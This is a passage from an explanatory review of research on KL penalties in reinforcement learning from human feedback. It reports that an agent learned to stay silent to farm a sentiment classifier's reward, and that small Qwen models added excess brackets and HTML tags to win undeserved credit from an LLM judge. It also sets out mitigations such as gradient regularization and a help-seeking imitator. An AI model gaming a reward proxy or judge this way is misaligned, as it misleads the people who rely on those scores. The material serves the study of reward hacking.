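The team also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base policy.

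The team first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. The reward outweighed a light penalty once the agent found a good strategy, while a heavy penalty kept the agent from making initial progress. They therefore built a network whose total KL divergence over a conversation couldn't exceed a set limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

The reward didn't score how much the teacher said. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these scores within 256 tokens. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing and produced silence less reliably.

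Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty replies, the base model was also likely to give another, so continuing added little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behavior than from the base model, which imitates it.

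When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82% of the time.

This result supports part of the theory, because the agent amplified a simple behaviour that was possible under its base policy. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple in general, because silence, though probably optimal here, would have been simple under any reward. The experiment produced an unhelpful teacher rather than a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic.

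### A base that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person it imitates, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. Suppose a pedestrian is on a crossing, and three hypotheses put the chance of driving on at 10%, 1% and 0%, and the chance of braking at 90%, 99% and 100%. The imitator then never drives on, brakes 90% of the time, and asks a human for help the other 10%.

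When the set is large enough, it contains the correct hypothesis with high probability. In that case, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so any limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. The imitator also gives zero probability to actions the person would never take, so a KL penalty rules them out.

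The imitator asks for help less often over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of it. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

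### KL penalties in recent comparisons

The KL penalty has worked better in more recent tests than it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although other methods often beat it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. In some runs an exact checker scored the answers, and in others a small language model judged them after being given the correct answer. Models trained without a penalty learned to get undeserved credit from the judge by adding excess brackets and new HTML tags.

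The alternative method, gradient regularization, penalizes the squared size of the gradient of expected reward. It favours solutions where small changes to the model barely change the reward, on the theory that a proxy's errors often form sharp peaks. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, exact checker | 1.5B model, exact checker |
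|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

With the fallible judge, the KL penalty prevented near-total failure in the larger model. With the exact checker, it made the smaller model worse, because there was less to protect against and the penalty still slowed learning. Gradient regularization did best in all four cases, but the paper acknowledges that it could also lead a model to a broad region where the proxy is wrong.

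The same team used a learned reward model to train models to follow instructions, and stopped each run early based on its win rate against reference answers. For a 3B model, the final win rate was 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The unpenalized run also stopped early, so the KL penalty must have provided a benefit here beyond that of early stopping.

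Other papers criticize the KL penalty and propose replacements. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) argues that KL and length penalties restrict only a model's outputs, without addressing the internal causes of reward hacking, and often reduce performance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that its own reward model and penalty beat the alternatives on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged some of those comparisons, and its judgement is also only a proxy for what people want.

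A KL penalty can also leave bad outputs in place. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, near the optimum, making bad outputs rarer must reduce the average return, which includes the penalty. If the optimum produces bad outputs with probability a, removing them and rescaling the remaining probabilities lowers this return by −β ln(1 − a). At β = 0.1, removing a 1% chance of bad output lowers it by only 0.001 points. The paper's training method made bad outputs rarer than training on a transformed reward did, at similar average return.

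### Whether the penalty does its job

Some disappointing results may come from how developers code the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions. The KL divergence is the average log density ratio of sampled answers, so a developer might add this ratio directly to the training loss. But the software then differentiates the ratio only for answers already drawn and ignores how changing the model would change which answers it draws. The resulting gradient averages exactly zero because probabilities sum to 1, so at any β the term adds noise but no consistent pull toward the base model.

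Subtracting the same ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. In tests with an accurate checker, Shah and colleagues found that this version trained stably and did better on both mathematics and other subjects, while the version with a zero average gradient was sometimes unstable. GRPO uses a less noisy estimate of the divergence in its loss. It also trained stably, but the estimate's average gradient at each token is that of the reversed penalty, KL(p0‖p), so GRPO doesn't quite optimize the objective whose optimum is the Gibbs distribution.

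A correctly implemented KL penalty can fail even when the reward is accurate on every training problem. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using rewards from an accurate answer checker. The model's training reward and answer length kept rising, but its accuracy on a separate set of competition problems peaked and then fell. The team went back to the best version of the model and continued training with a KL penalty toward it. Penalty weights up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Two estimators of the divergence gave the same pattern, including one with the correct gradient.

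Huang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary reward hacking because the checker made no mistakes. They blame shortcuts that work on the training problems but not on new ones. They also argue that the penalty lets a model drop other good methods as long as it keeps some that the reference model used. Their alternative adds a correct answer from the best version of the model to every group of answers used in training, and optimizes a mixture of the current model and that version. With this method, accuracy on the competition problems kept rising.
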